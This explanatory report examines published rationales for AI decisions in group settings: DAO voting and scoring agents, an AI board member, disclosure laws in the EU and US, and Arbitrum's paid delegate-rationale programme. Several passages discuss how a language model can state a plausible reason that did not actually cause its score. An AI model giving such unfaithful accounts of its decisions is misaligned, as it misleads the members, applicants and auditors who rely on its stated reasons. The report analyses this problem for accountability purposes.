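# Published Reasons for AI Decisions in Collective Decision-Making: What Disclosure Can and Cannot Show

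## What is a published AI rationale?

A published AI rationale is a statement, available to a group's members or to the public, of why an AI system made or recommended a decision. In collective decision-making, many people have a stake in one choice that applies to all of them, as when a cooperative's assembly adopts a budget or the members of a grant fund choose which applicants to fund. Most members do not sit through the whole process, so they learn what the group decided and rely on someone to tell them why. When software does part of the work, that explanation often comes from the software or the people who run it.

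Much of the experimenting happens in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes how their rules sit in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). Members vote on proposals with tokens, usually one vote per token, or hand their voting power to a delegate. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) explains that many delegate because studying a proposal takes effort and one small holder has little chance of changing the result. The same shortage of attention makes AI attractive to DAOs. Balietti and colleagues warn that AI decisions remain largely opaque and that nobody is accountable for them, which are roughly the problems a rationale is supposed to address.

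### What an AI system can do in a group decision

An AI system can advise members, summarise their views, score proposals, vote as a delegate, or decide alone. *Who Does What?* (2026) catalogues the roles people assign to language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text), including a "consensus generator" and a "criteria applicator", which are close to the summariser and the scorer here. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) covers only the discussion stage and identifies four roles: moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes AI that assists members from AI that represents them. This distinction is more useful for rationales because members can ignore an assistant's bad advice, whereas a representative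 has already acted on their behalf.

Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, built an agent that recommends how to vote, and ran it on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Given a proposal's web address, the agent collects its text and options, the votes so far and how the lead changed, the forum discussion with a score for its mood, and similar past proposals. It also collects the organisation's token price and the value of the assets users have placed in its software, for three days either side of the vote. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, then uses this information to choose one option from the ballot and write a justification. The model's written instructions (the prompt) are to choose whatever maximises the organisation's long-term growth.

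The agent's choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. The paper's own breakdown gives reason not to read too much into that gap.

Most of these votes were lopsided, with the winning option taking 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winner held 60% or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. By share of voting power, the agent and humans were nearly equal, at 0.912 and 0.908. The running tallies explain little of the agent's success, since it still matched 91.7% of outcomes without tallies or forum discussion. All of this was simulation, and Capponi and colleagues report figures only for the votes, not for the justifications.

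The group determines whether such a program is an adviser or a delegate. If a DAO gave it tokens to vote with, the same output would be a vote.

On AI summarisers, *Agora* (2026) reports an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which an AI mediator wrote statements of common ground for groups of people. Participants often preferred these to statements by human mediators, and rated them higher on clarity, informativeness and perceived impartiality. But perceived impartiality is a weak guarantee of actual impartiality, because a summary that drops a minority's objection can look fair to everyone who did not share the objection. A useful rationale for a summary would therefore show which contributions the AI included and which it left out.

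The scorer has its most explicit form in a design by Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*. Their complaint about ordinary DAO votes is that members see the tally and never learn why a proposal failed. QOC stands for question, options, criteria. The group fixes a question (should we fund this project?), the options (yes or no), and a set of criteria with weights. Each option *o* then gets a mark from 0 to 100 on each criterion *j*, and its total is the weighted sum

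S(o) = Σ w(j) × e(o, j)

where w(j) is the weight of the criterion and e(o, j) the mark. The option with the highest total wins, and members receive a report with the marks on every criterion. Jansen and Verdot want DAOs to adopt this in three steps. At first humans give the marks. Later, AI agents that stand in for different groups of stakeholders give them, and humans take the final decision. In the last step the agents' total is the decision, with no human review, which makes the AI a sole decider.

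Jansen and Verdot tested the idea on 102 past votes of one organisation, PowerDAO. The scores from GPT-4-mini led to the same decision as the members' in 66.7% of cases, those from GPT-5-mini in 54.9%, and those from GPT-5 in about 52%. PowerDAO had approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so approving everything would have matched the members' decisions 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the three models. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5's strictness may still be useful where a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. But with errors weighted that way, GPT-5's weighted errors total 76, compared with 70 for rejecting everything. A report can therefore show every criterion and score even when the scores poorly reflect the members' judgement.

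According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain proposed in February 2026 that each DAO member have an AI agent to vote on their behalf. The agent would be trained on that member's past actions. The post is by the promoters of a rival scheme, who accept Buterin's diagnosis of low turnout and concentrated power but want humans to keep the vote, protected by cryptography. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), he had been cautious a month earlier, recommending AI to reduce decision fatigue at a level that supports human judgment, short of full-scale adoption. *Habermolt* (2026), which deals with AI representatives in deliberation, adds that people must be able to inspect and correct what an agent said in their name. The first reader of a personal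 agent's rationale is therefore the person whose vote it cast, who can compare it with their own opinion.

An AI system has also served as a voting member of a real board. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state wealth fund, appointed a system named SKAI to its board of directors in October 2025. By early January it had taken part in six meetings, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), which reports on a briefing by one of the fund's managers. SKAI produces a conclusion on each of the three to seven items on an agenda and votes on that basis. It voted for almost every item, as did the other directors, so its votes are consistent with nearly any set of reasons. In a reply to minority shareholders, quoted in TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the financial regulator then took the view that only a natural person may sit on such a board.

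### A community fund

A hypothetical community fund uses an AI system to assess applications for small grants. The system scores each application from 0 to 10 on need, feasibility and reach (how many people the project would serve). Need has a weight of 0.5, feasibility 0.3 and reach 0.2. The fund awards a grant to every application whose weighted total is at least 6.0.

Suppose a group applies to the fund to open a tool-lending library. The system gives the application 7 for need, 4 for feasibility and 5 for reach. The weighted total is 3.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 5.7, and the fund rejects it.

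The work has two stages. First, a language model produces the scores, such as the 4 for feasibility, and an outsider cannot reproduce this step with arithmetic. The scores are then weighted and added. Anyone with the three scores and the weights can check this second step by recomputation, which means repeating the sum to see whether it comes to 5.7.

### Kinds of disclosure

The fund could publish very little about this refusal or a great deal. The table runs from least to most.

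| Kind of disclosure | What the fund would publish |
|---|---|
| Notice | An AI system scored this application |
| List of decision factors | Need, feasibility and reach counted |
| Weights | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a pass mark of 6.0 |
| Reasons for one decision | Scores of 7, 4 and 5; feasibility is low because the group has no premises |
| Counterfactual | With a 5 for feasibility the total would have been 6.0, and the fund would have paid |
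| Self-explanation | The model's own answer when someone asks why it gave a 4 |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote before it gave the 4 |
| Full record | The application as the model received it, the prompt, the model version and the code |

Some deciders have kept no usable record. Urrutia-Oñate, in *Who Decides When AI Decides?*, recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a government algorithm flagged tens of thousands of families as fraud risks and no record showed how any one family had been scored. A notice that AI is being used provides slightly more information. People Powered's *Recommendations for AI and platforms implementing AI* recommends that builders of participation platforms disclose where AI appears and what it is for. Legal duties may require more, depending on the decision.

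The fund's decision factors and their weights describe its policy, which is the same for every applicant. By a rationale, most people mean the reasons for one decision, and human delegates already publish these. DRepTalk's *How to write a Cardano DRep vote rationale* explains that a delegate on the Cardano blockchain can write a document and link it to the vote on the ledger. The link establishes which vote the document belongs to, but not whether it gives the delegate's real reasons. The same limit applies to a rationale published by an AI.

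Some counterfactuals are easier to establish than others. The scoring weights show that a 5 for feasibility, instead of a 4, would have changed the decision. The applicants would rather know whether a signed lease would have raised that score to a 5, but someone would have to change the application and run the model again to find out.

Models write both self-explanations and reasoning traces. A model writes a self-explanation when someone asks for an account, and a reasoning trace while working toward its answer. People Powered describes the trace as showing how a model reached its answer. This is accurate only if the text matches the process, which is an empirical question. A longer disclosure is therefore not always more trustworthy, so a page of reasoning trace may be less useful to the tool library than the three scores.

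The full record comes closest to letting an outsider repeat the decision. Capponi and colleagues provide a good part of such a record by printing the DAO-AI prompts and naming the model. In a stronger version, the operator supplies a cryptographic proof that a given program produced a given output. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) survey these methods and find a trade-off. An outsider can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but current proof systems do not allow this for a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). Even a perfect proof of this kind would show which model ran on which input, but not why the model gave a 4.

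### Three questions to ask of a rationale

Suppose the fund publishes one sentence about the tool library, saying that feasibility is low because the group has no premises. A reader can ask whether this is true, whether it is a proper reason under the fund's rules, and whether it caused the low score. People tend to treat these as one question, but a rationale can meet one of these tests and fail another.

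The factual question is the easiest, because someone can answer it by checking the application for a lease. The rules question requires checking the fund's rulebook to see whether having premises belongs under feasibility and whether the scores add up as the rules say. If the sentence passes both checks, it is a justification, a reason that would support the decision whether or not it produced the decision.

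The causal question is about faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the output. Suppose the model gave the tool library's application a 4 because it was clumsily written, but the published reason was that the group has no premises. The group does lack premises, and premises do count. But if the group responded by signing a lease and applied again with the same clumsy writing, it would get another 4.

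If the model overlooked a lease in an attachment, "no premises" is false but is still what lowered the score, and the group has strong grounds for appeal. The model might also mark the group down for its neighbourhood, in breach of the rules, and the rationale might state this. That rationale would be faithful and useful to an audit, in which someone other than the decider checks whether the decision came about as claimed and as the rules require. None of this depends on plausibility, which is how convincing a reader finds the text, because the sentence about premises sounds equally reasonable in all these cases.

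The causal question arises in practice with DAO-AI, whose prompt instructs the model to include lessons from similar proposals and counts of forum sentiment in its stated reason. A justification may therefore cite forum sentiment because the instructions ask for it. When Capponi and colleagues compared the agent's choices with and without the live discussion and the tallies, the choice differed on 134 proposals, about 4% of the total. The agent picked the same option either way on the rest, so a reader who finds forum sentiment among its reasons cannot tell from the text whether it affected the choice.

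## What must be disclosed, and to whom?

Whether the law can help the tool library get an honest answer depends first on who is asking. Most laws on automated decisions protect the person a decision affects, such as a borrower, a job applicant or a courier. They give little protection to the members of a group that decides on their behalf, although a cooperative or a DAO that promises to publish its reasons usually means to inform those members.

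The laws also differ in what the decider must disclose, whether the disclosure must be accurate, and who may check it. Several require the reason to be true but give the recipient no way to verify it.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information this meant.

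The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled part of the question in a dispute over a phone contract worth ten euros a month. A mobile operator had refused the customer, known as CK, after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. CK obtained a decision requiring the agency to explain the check. The Maltese data protection authority, IDPC, reports that the Austrian court responsible for enforcing the decision did not know what the agency had to do in practice. It asked the Court of Justice in February 2022, which answered three years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

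According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Giving the person a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead provide a counterfactual, telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

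The words "actually applied" nearly make faithfulness a legal requirement. An operator does not comply if it describes a procedure that its software does not follow. The judgment gives less guidance on cases where the operator cannot tell why its system made a decision.

These duties may not apply to the community fund. The GDPR protects natural persons, so the tool library has no such right if it applies as an association, but a resident who asks for a hardship grant in her own name might. The fund could also argue that a committee of volunteers makes the final decision, but that argument is weak if the volunteers approve whatever the model scores highly. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated producing a score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI adviser if decision-makers nearly always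 follow its recommendations about people.

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines of 21 April 2026 distinguish general from specific explanations, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Under the guidelines, organisations should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they should also give a specific explanation that covers the personal data that counted in that case, the weights in that decision and any intermediate scores.

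For the fund, this would mean printing the three criteria and their weights on the application form. A resident the fund refused could then ask for her scores and the parts of her application that led to them.

This is harder when a language model gives the scores. For complex models, the authority discusses naming the factors that played an important role and explaining how the data would have to change to produce a different outcome. It warns that organisations may need to supplement both techniques. It also wants firm wording, and cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" unclear. That advice is sensible for a company that knows its reasons and is being evasive, but a fund that does not know why the model gave a 4 would be more honest if it said "possibly". The draft, which was open for comment until 26 May 2026, is evidence of how the authority reads the GDPR,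 not binding law.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, adds a further right. When a deployer (the organisation using a system) bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, such as when a person signs off on it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including employment, education and access to essential services.

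Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect this classification. The guidelines would also treat several systems whose joint output influences one decision as a single system, so an operator could not avoid the classification by splitting the work between systems. But a provider may exempt its own system through self-assessment if the system poses no significant risk and, for example, does only preparatory work.

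The right in Article 86 appears to have taken effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, though it is hard to be sure. In July the EU's AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed many high-risk rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III as moved to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August.

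However, the rules the EU postponed include those for classifying systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not yet apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already exists. The applicant's reading seems better, but it might not succeed. The GDPR may also change. Kowalski notes that a separate proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

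### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An applicant can be a cooperative or an association, so the tool library would have a stronger claim to reasons if a lender had refused it a loan.

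The official commentary on Regulation B also requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender scored the age of the applicant's car, and that was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even though the applicant may not see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

An accurate reason need not be the only accurate one. The commentary allows a lender to select principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. It may also compare them with the average among all applicants. Suppose the fund did the same for the tool library, whose weighted points were 3.5 for need, 1.2 for feasibility and 1.0 for reach:

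- If the groups that only just passed averaged 3.2, 1.7 and 1.1, the library fell furthest short on feasibility.
- If all applicants together averaged 4.0, 1.2 and 1.0, it fell short only on need.

A lender in this position could report either factor and comply. The two notices would send the applicant off to fix different things.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* extends the duty to give reasons well beyond credit. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers any system that "materially influences" a decision about an individual, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example through a score or recommendation. The duty applies even if a human makes the final decision.

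AI advisers and scorers can therefore fall under the Colorado law, but the legislature left out tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. This gap is significant for collective decisions because a one-sided summary can steer an assembly as effectively as a low score, and the law would not require the tool's operator to give anyone an explanation.

Within thirty days of a refusal, the decider must send the person a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The decider must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The statute does not require the decider to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the decider to state the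 principal reasons "with specificity".

The draft's examples require fairly detailed disclosure of scores and inferences. A tenant who had to pay a larger deposit because of a risk score would learn the score, 82 out of 100 in the example, and the data behind it. An employer that inferred a candidate's socioeconomic status from where they had lived and worked would have to disclose that inference. Under such a rule, a decider in a covered field would have to disclose that it marked people down for their neighbourhood. Elsewhere the draft requires less detail, and "credit score and length of employment" counts as specific enough.

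The Department revised the draft in October. It adopted final rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). According to the same article, a lender's federal credit notice can satisfy the Colorado duty if it also meets the state's requirements.

*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, warned that under the August draft, a tool would be unusable for hiring in the state if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. This would put real pressure on vendors of older scoring software, but less on vendors of language models, because these models will write a reason for any output on request, whether or not it is the real one.

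California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, are closer to the GDPR. If a person asks, the business must explain the logic well enough for that person to understand how the system used their information to produce its output. The rules apply only where the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they would exclude many AI advisers that Colorado would cover.

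### Disclosure to a group

It is very hard for an individual to judge a scoring system from the one decision they see. The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses this by requiring delivery and ride-hailing platforms to inform workers' representatives as well as workers. Platforms must disclose which automated systems they use to monitor workers or make decisions about them, along with the main parameters and their relative importance. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

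Representatives receive this information in full detail before a system comes into use. They can bring in an expert of their choice, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. They also take part in an evaluation of the system's effects at least every two years. A suspended courier knows only her own case, but representatives who hear from hundreds of couriers can ask whether the declared parameters explain which of them lost their accounts.

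French law requires the fullest disclosure of the calculation itself, but only from public bodies. Someone who receives an individual administrative decision involving an algorithm can request the data, parameters and weights applied to their case, and a description of the operations the system performed. Public bodies with at least fifty staff must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online. If the tool library had applied to a French city that scored applications the way the fund does, the library could request everything it needed to repeat the calculation that produced 5.7.

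It still could not repeat the step in which the model chose a 4. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. A language model with fixed parameters does not revise its own rules between applications, so it may well pass this test while remaining just as hard to explain.

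Australia requires disclosure to the whole public, but of very little information. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions that could significantly affect people involve their computer programs, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. This rule does not require them to tell rejected applicants anything about their own cases.

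The table compares these laws on the four points. The Colorado row combines the statute with the August draft of its rules.

| Law | Who receives the disclosure | What it contains | Accuracy standard | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The affected person, on request | Logic of the automated decision | Procedure "actually applied" | Data protection authorities, courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | Role of the system, main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | National authorities |
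| Platform Work Directive | Workers, their representatives, authorities | Main parameters and their importance | Clear and intelligible | Representatives with an expert, authorities |
| French administrative law | The affected person; in part, everyone | Data, parameters, weights, operations | Parameters as applied to the case | The recipient in part, courts |
| Regulation B | The credit applicant | Principal reasons | Factors "actually considered or scored" | Regulators, courts |
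| Colorado | The affected person | Role of the system, principal reasons | Accurate, not misleading | The attorney general |
| California | The affected person, on request | Logic and outcome | Enough to understand the output | State privacy agency, attorney general |
| Australia | Everyone | Kinds of data and decisions | Clear and up to date | Privacy regulator |

None of these laws helps a member who wants to understand her own group's decision. Suppose a housing cooperative's AI recommends one roofing contractor over another. All the members will pay for the roof, but none can demand an explanation as an affected person, because the decision is not about any of them. The same goes for token holders in a DAO. Members who want a rationale and the means to check it generally have to write that requirement into the group's own rules.

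### True reasons that the recipient cannot check

Suppose a lender used the fund's model and gave an applicant's lack of premises as the reason for its decision, when clumsy writing in the application had lowered the score. The notice would breach Regulation B because it would not describe the factor the lender scored. But the applicant would have only the notice and its own application. It could not run the model on a better-written version, and other applicants' files are confidential. Regulation B allows applicants to sue, and a court can then order the lender to produce its records, but someone must first suspect that the plausible reason in the notice is false.

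Colorado gives the recipient less recourse, because only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming it would take an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030 the attorney general must normally offer a company sixty days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

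The attorney general's office has also indicated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this statement is not binding. For published rationales, the more serious problem is that this focus leaves aside unintentional errors, such as when an operator passes on a model's stated reason in good faith but the reason had nothing to do with the score.

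Enforcement has not begun. xAI is challenging the law in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until fourteen days after the judge rules on xAI's motion to block it. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file that motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that both sides jointly requested the order and that companies must still comply from 1 January. An earlier stay of the state's original 2024 AI law was not a ruling on the merits either, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

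That original law never took effect, and its replacement is weaker for auditing. According to Jones Walker, the legislature dropped annual impact assessments and a duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within ninety days, among other requirements. These would have produced evidence about a system's behaviour across many people. The new law mostly requires notices about single decisions. Deciders must keep records for three years, but the examples in the statute are version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes. The statute does not specifically mention the prompt, the input or the model's output, which an auditor would want first.

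The Act may not apply to public bodies. It lists essential government services among the fields it covers, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law considers state and local governments exempt and only encourages them to comply.

An individual in Colorado can obtain a human review of the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. If the tool library's case fell under the law, this review could help a great deal if the model had overlooked a lease. It would help less if the model had given a score of 4 for bad reasons, because the right to correct data does not cover scores, predictions or opinions.

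The company appoints the reviewer, so the review is an appeal rather than an audit. The company can also refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable", but according to National Law Review, the final rules require it to support a refusal with specific evidence.

### Trade secrets and gaming

In CK's case, the Court of Justice accepted that a company selling a scoring system has an interest in keeping its workings private, but did not let the company judge that interest itself. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as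 a procedure behind closed doors. The applicant may never see the secret, but the authority or court does, and can compare it with the explanation.

The Dutch draft applies the same idea to ordinary requests. A general worry about secrecy is not enough to justify limiting an explanation, and Hogan Lovells report that the organisation must specify the interest at stake. It still has to explain what the algorithm does and tell the person that the explanation is limited and why.

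In Colorado, a decider can withhold a trade secret if it notifies the consumer that it has done so. The August draft was stricter with developers, who would have to cite a legal basis for withholding information and supply a substitute that does not reveal the secret. The developer's duty matters because most groups will use a model that somebody else built. The statute requires a decider to pass on details of the system and its data only to the extent that the developer has provided them, so the notice may lack any details the developer left out.

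A fund like the one in the example should rarely have a good excuse for keeping its criteria, weights and scores secret. It owns them and can publish them without revealing anything about the language model's internals.

Applicants may game the scoring by exploiting whatever they learn about it. The Dutch authority treats this risk like trade secrets, as a possible reason to limit an explanation but never to refuse one. The seriousness of the risk depends on the factor disclosed. If the fund announces that secure premises raise the feasibility score, some groups will sign a lease, which is what the fund wants. If it reveals that the model favours applications containing the phrase "community resilience", applicants will soon add the phrase. But then the model is rewarding something the fund does not care about, and secrecy mainly protects the applicants who have already found out.

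Fraud detection is the harder case because disclosure can help fraudsters avoid being caught. Colorado excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology from its definition of a consequential decision, and separately allows companies to withhold explanations that would compromise fraud-prevention programmes required by law. Such an exclusion can harm the people who most need an explanation, such as the families wrongly flagged in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

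## What happened where giving reasons became compulsory?

Many duties to explain automated decisions are too new to have much of a record. Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on top of Ethereum, has a longer one. In 2024 it began paying delegates to explain their votes, and it has changed the terms several times since, mostly because the explanations disappointed the people paying for them. Giving reasons was compulsory only in the sense that delegates who gave none lost money, though they kept the right to vote.

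### Paying for rationales at Arbitrum

Under SEED Gov's *Experimental Incentive System for Active ArbitrumDAO Delegates*, which members approved in December 2023, up to 50 delegates could earn as much as 5,000 ARB (the DAO's token) a month, depending on their score. Delegates needed 60 points to qualify. Posting rationales was worth up to 25 points, as much as voting on the blockchain. The manager calculated these points by multiplying 25 by the share of votes for which a delegate had posted a rationale.

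Machine-written text appeared almost immediately. In the spring of 2024 the manager announced, in SEEDGov's *Delegates Incentive Program Announcements & Updates*, that it would no longer count comments written with AI tools. One delegate asked how anyone could prove that a comment came from a language model. SEEDGov replied that its team read every comment, and that four months of doing so had made it better at judging which were great, average or spam. This didn't quite answer the question, since a reader may learn to spot empty comments without being able to tell who or what wrote them.

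The next version gave rationales less weight. chvax.eth's *Arbitrum DAO Delegate Incentive Program*, a copy of the September 2024 proposal, shows that rationales fell from 25 points to 10, while feedback on proposals rose from 15 to 30. Delegates could now earn up to $7,000 a month. The manager would now score feedback for quality, which required two full-time administrators at $192,000 a year. The plan also allowed for time and resources to train an AI to automate this work.

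In February 2025 SEEDGov stopped scoring rationales separately. *Introducing v1.6* (2025) explains that few rationales had been valuable and that the score was "easily farmable". Delegates could, with very little effort, collect about 15% of the 65 points they needed. After that, a rationale earned points only if the manager thought it useful, for example because it influenced a vote or improved a proposal before the final vote.

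This dealt with the farming, but it meant the manager had to judge other people's reasons. In its midterm report, SEEDGov (2025) records that the number of delegates receiving payment fell from 48 in January to 24 in February, and that disputes over subjective scores took up a growing share of its work. Stricter reading was not the only cause of the fall, because the same update also reduced the voting scores of delegates with little voting power.

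Some delegates thought the scoring was producing bad text. One complained in *Delegate Incentive Program Questions and Feedback* that the recent AI comments and spam resulted from the rules. Another argued in *Revert the Delegate Incentive Program (DIP) to Version 1.5* that subjective criteria encouraged formulaic posts. Both stood to benefit from easier terms, but the complaint is plausible because delegates who know the manager rewards depth and clarity will try to sound deep and clear, and language models are good at producing text that sounds that way.

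### Two expulsions

Early in 2025 SEEDGov expelled two delegates, KuiClub and Duokongcrypto, from the programme. According to *Delegate Incentive Program Removal Wave #1*, they had commented on the same proposals within a short time of each other, in similar words. SEEDGov believed they were coordinating. It also accused them of posting generic, low-value comments and abusing tools such as ChatGPT, which it considered acceptable for translation and grammar.

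SEEDGov had first raised the use of AI with Duokongcrypto in the August before the expulsions. In November it contacted both delegates about the mirrored posts. The mirroring then stopped and their contributions improved slightly, but the quality dropped again in January. The ban was permanent, although either delegate could ask the DAO to vote on it, and both could keep voting as unpaid delegates.

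The case is weaker evidence about AI than it first looks. Two accounts posting near-identical comments would have been suspicious if they had written every word by hand. And when other delegates asked what counted as "excessive" use of AI, one of them listed several things a person might do:

- paste in a proposal and tell the model to comment on it
- tell the model to write something that agrees with the proposal
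- give the model three opinions and have it build a comment around them
- write bullet points in another language and have the model turn them into English.

In the last two cases, the opinions come from the delegate, and the model only supplies the prose. The finished comments might look the same in all four cases. A ban on AI text would therefore punish some delegates who gave their real reasons and miss anyone who typed insincere reasons themselves.

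All of this evidence concerns people who use AI to write reasons, not AI voters. A delegate who votes first and then asks a chatbot for a justification has their own reasons, good or bad, which the published text may hide. With an AI voter, the open question is whether the published reasons faithfully reflect how it reached its decision.

### A deadline and a reward

By late 2025 Arbitrum had been through several versions of the programme, and voters had rejected one called DIP 2.0. Its replacement, the *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*, was meant to be simpler. It would pay delegates with at least 200,000 ARB of voting power for each vote on which they posted a rationale within five days of its end, provided they took part in at least 75% of the month's votes. The programme excluded platforms that enable "non-human activity", meaning AI agents.

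The delegate paulofonseca predicted that this would fill the forum with AI slop. If any rationale qualified, he argued, delegates would post whatever met the requirement. But if somebody had to judge the rationales' quality, the programme would return to subjective scoring, with its delays and administrative costs. He recommended paying people only for voting. The most respected delegates, he said, already explained their votes without being paid to, because they wanted to attract more delegated tokens.

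Others thought reputation would prevent the worst posts. One said that everyone would notice slop, and that a few bad posts were better than delegates keeping their reasons to themselves. The organisers suggested judging a rationale by whether it represented the delegate's view, not by whether it was brilliant. Paulofonseca asked how they could tell. Nobody had a good answer, and further down the *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* thread one supporter said that if readers cannot distinguish human text from AI text, they have to accept that.

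The proposal passed in December. OpCo, which runs such programmes for the DAO, set the programme's term as the calendar year 2026 in its *RAD Kick-off Update* (2026).

At first, a delegate who posted no rationale lost the whole reward for that vote, though the manager did not always enforce this. In the February results, *Rewarding Active Delegates* (2026), the manager admitted paying the delegate Gauntlet for a rationale that was 22 hours late, after Curia, another forum participant, noticed the discrepancy. It had made an exception because several delegates were travelling to a conference. In March, only 13 of 36 enrolled delegates received a reward, and about 39% of those who voted had not posted a rationale on time.

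OpCo then concluded that the rule was not working. Its *RAD Update #3* (2026) lists late or missing rationales as the most common reason delegates failed to qualify. OpCo also conceded that a delegate could satisfy the rule by writing that they voted for a proposal because they liked it, and said the requirement had become "a pointless matter of bureaucracy". Most delegates who replied welcomed a lighter penalty. One objected that even an unsubstantial rationale requirement prompts people to read a proposal before voting on it, and that a weak filter is still worth having.

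Starting with votes that opened in May, delegates lost 10% of the reward for a missing rationale instead of all of it (OpCo, *RAD Eligibility Requirements Update*, 2026). The table shows how often enrolled delegates who voted also posted a rationale on time.

| Month (2026) | Penalty for no timely rationale | Votes by enrolled delegates | With a timely rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Whole reward | 88 | 60 (68%) |
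| May | 10% | 109 | 53 (49%) |
| June | 10% | 123 | 82 (67%) |
| July | 10% | 117 | 70 (60%) |
| August | 10% | 78 | 48 (62%) |

Part of the drop in May comes from an election to the DAO's Security Council, in which only 11 of 31 voters explained themselves on time, so the drop is not simply a response to the lower penalty. Without that election the figure for May is 54%. Over the four months from May to August it is 59%, compared with 68% in April and about 61% in March. These comparisons are rough because each month had different proposals. Even so, the threat of losing the entire reward seems to have produced surprisingly few extra rationales.

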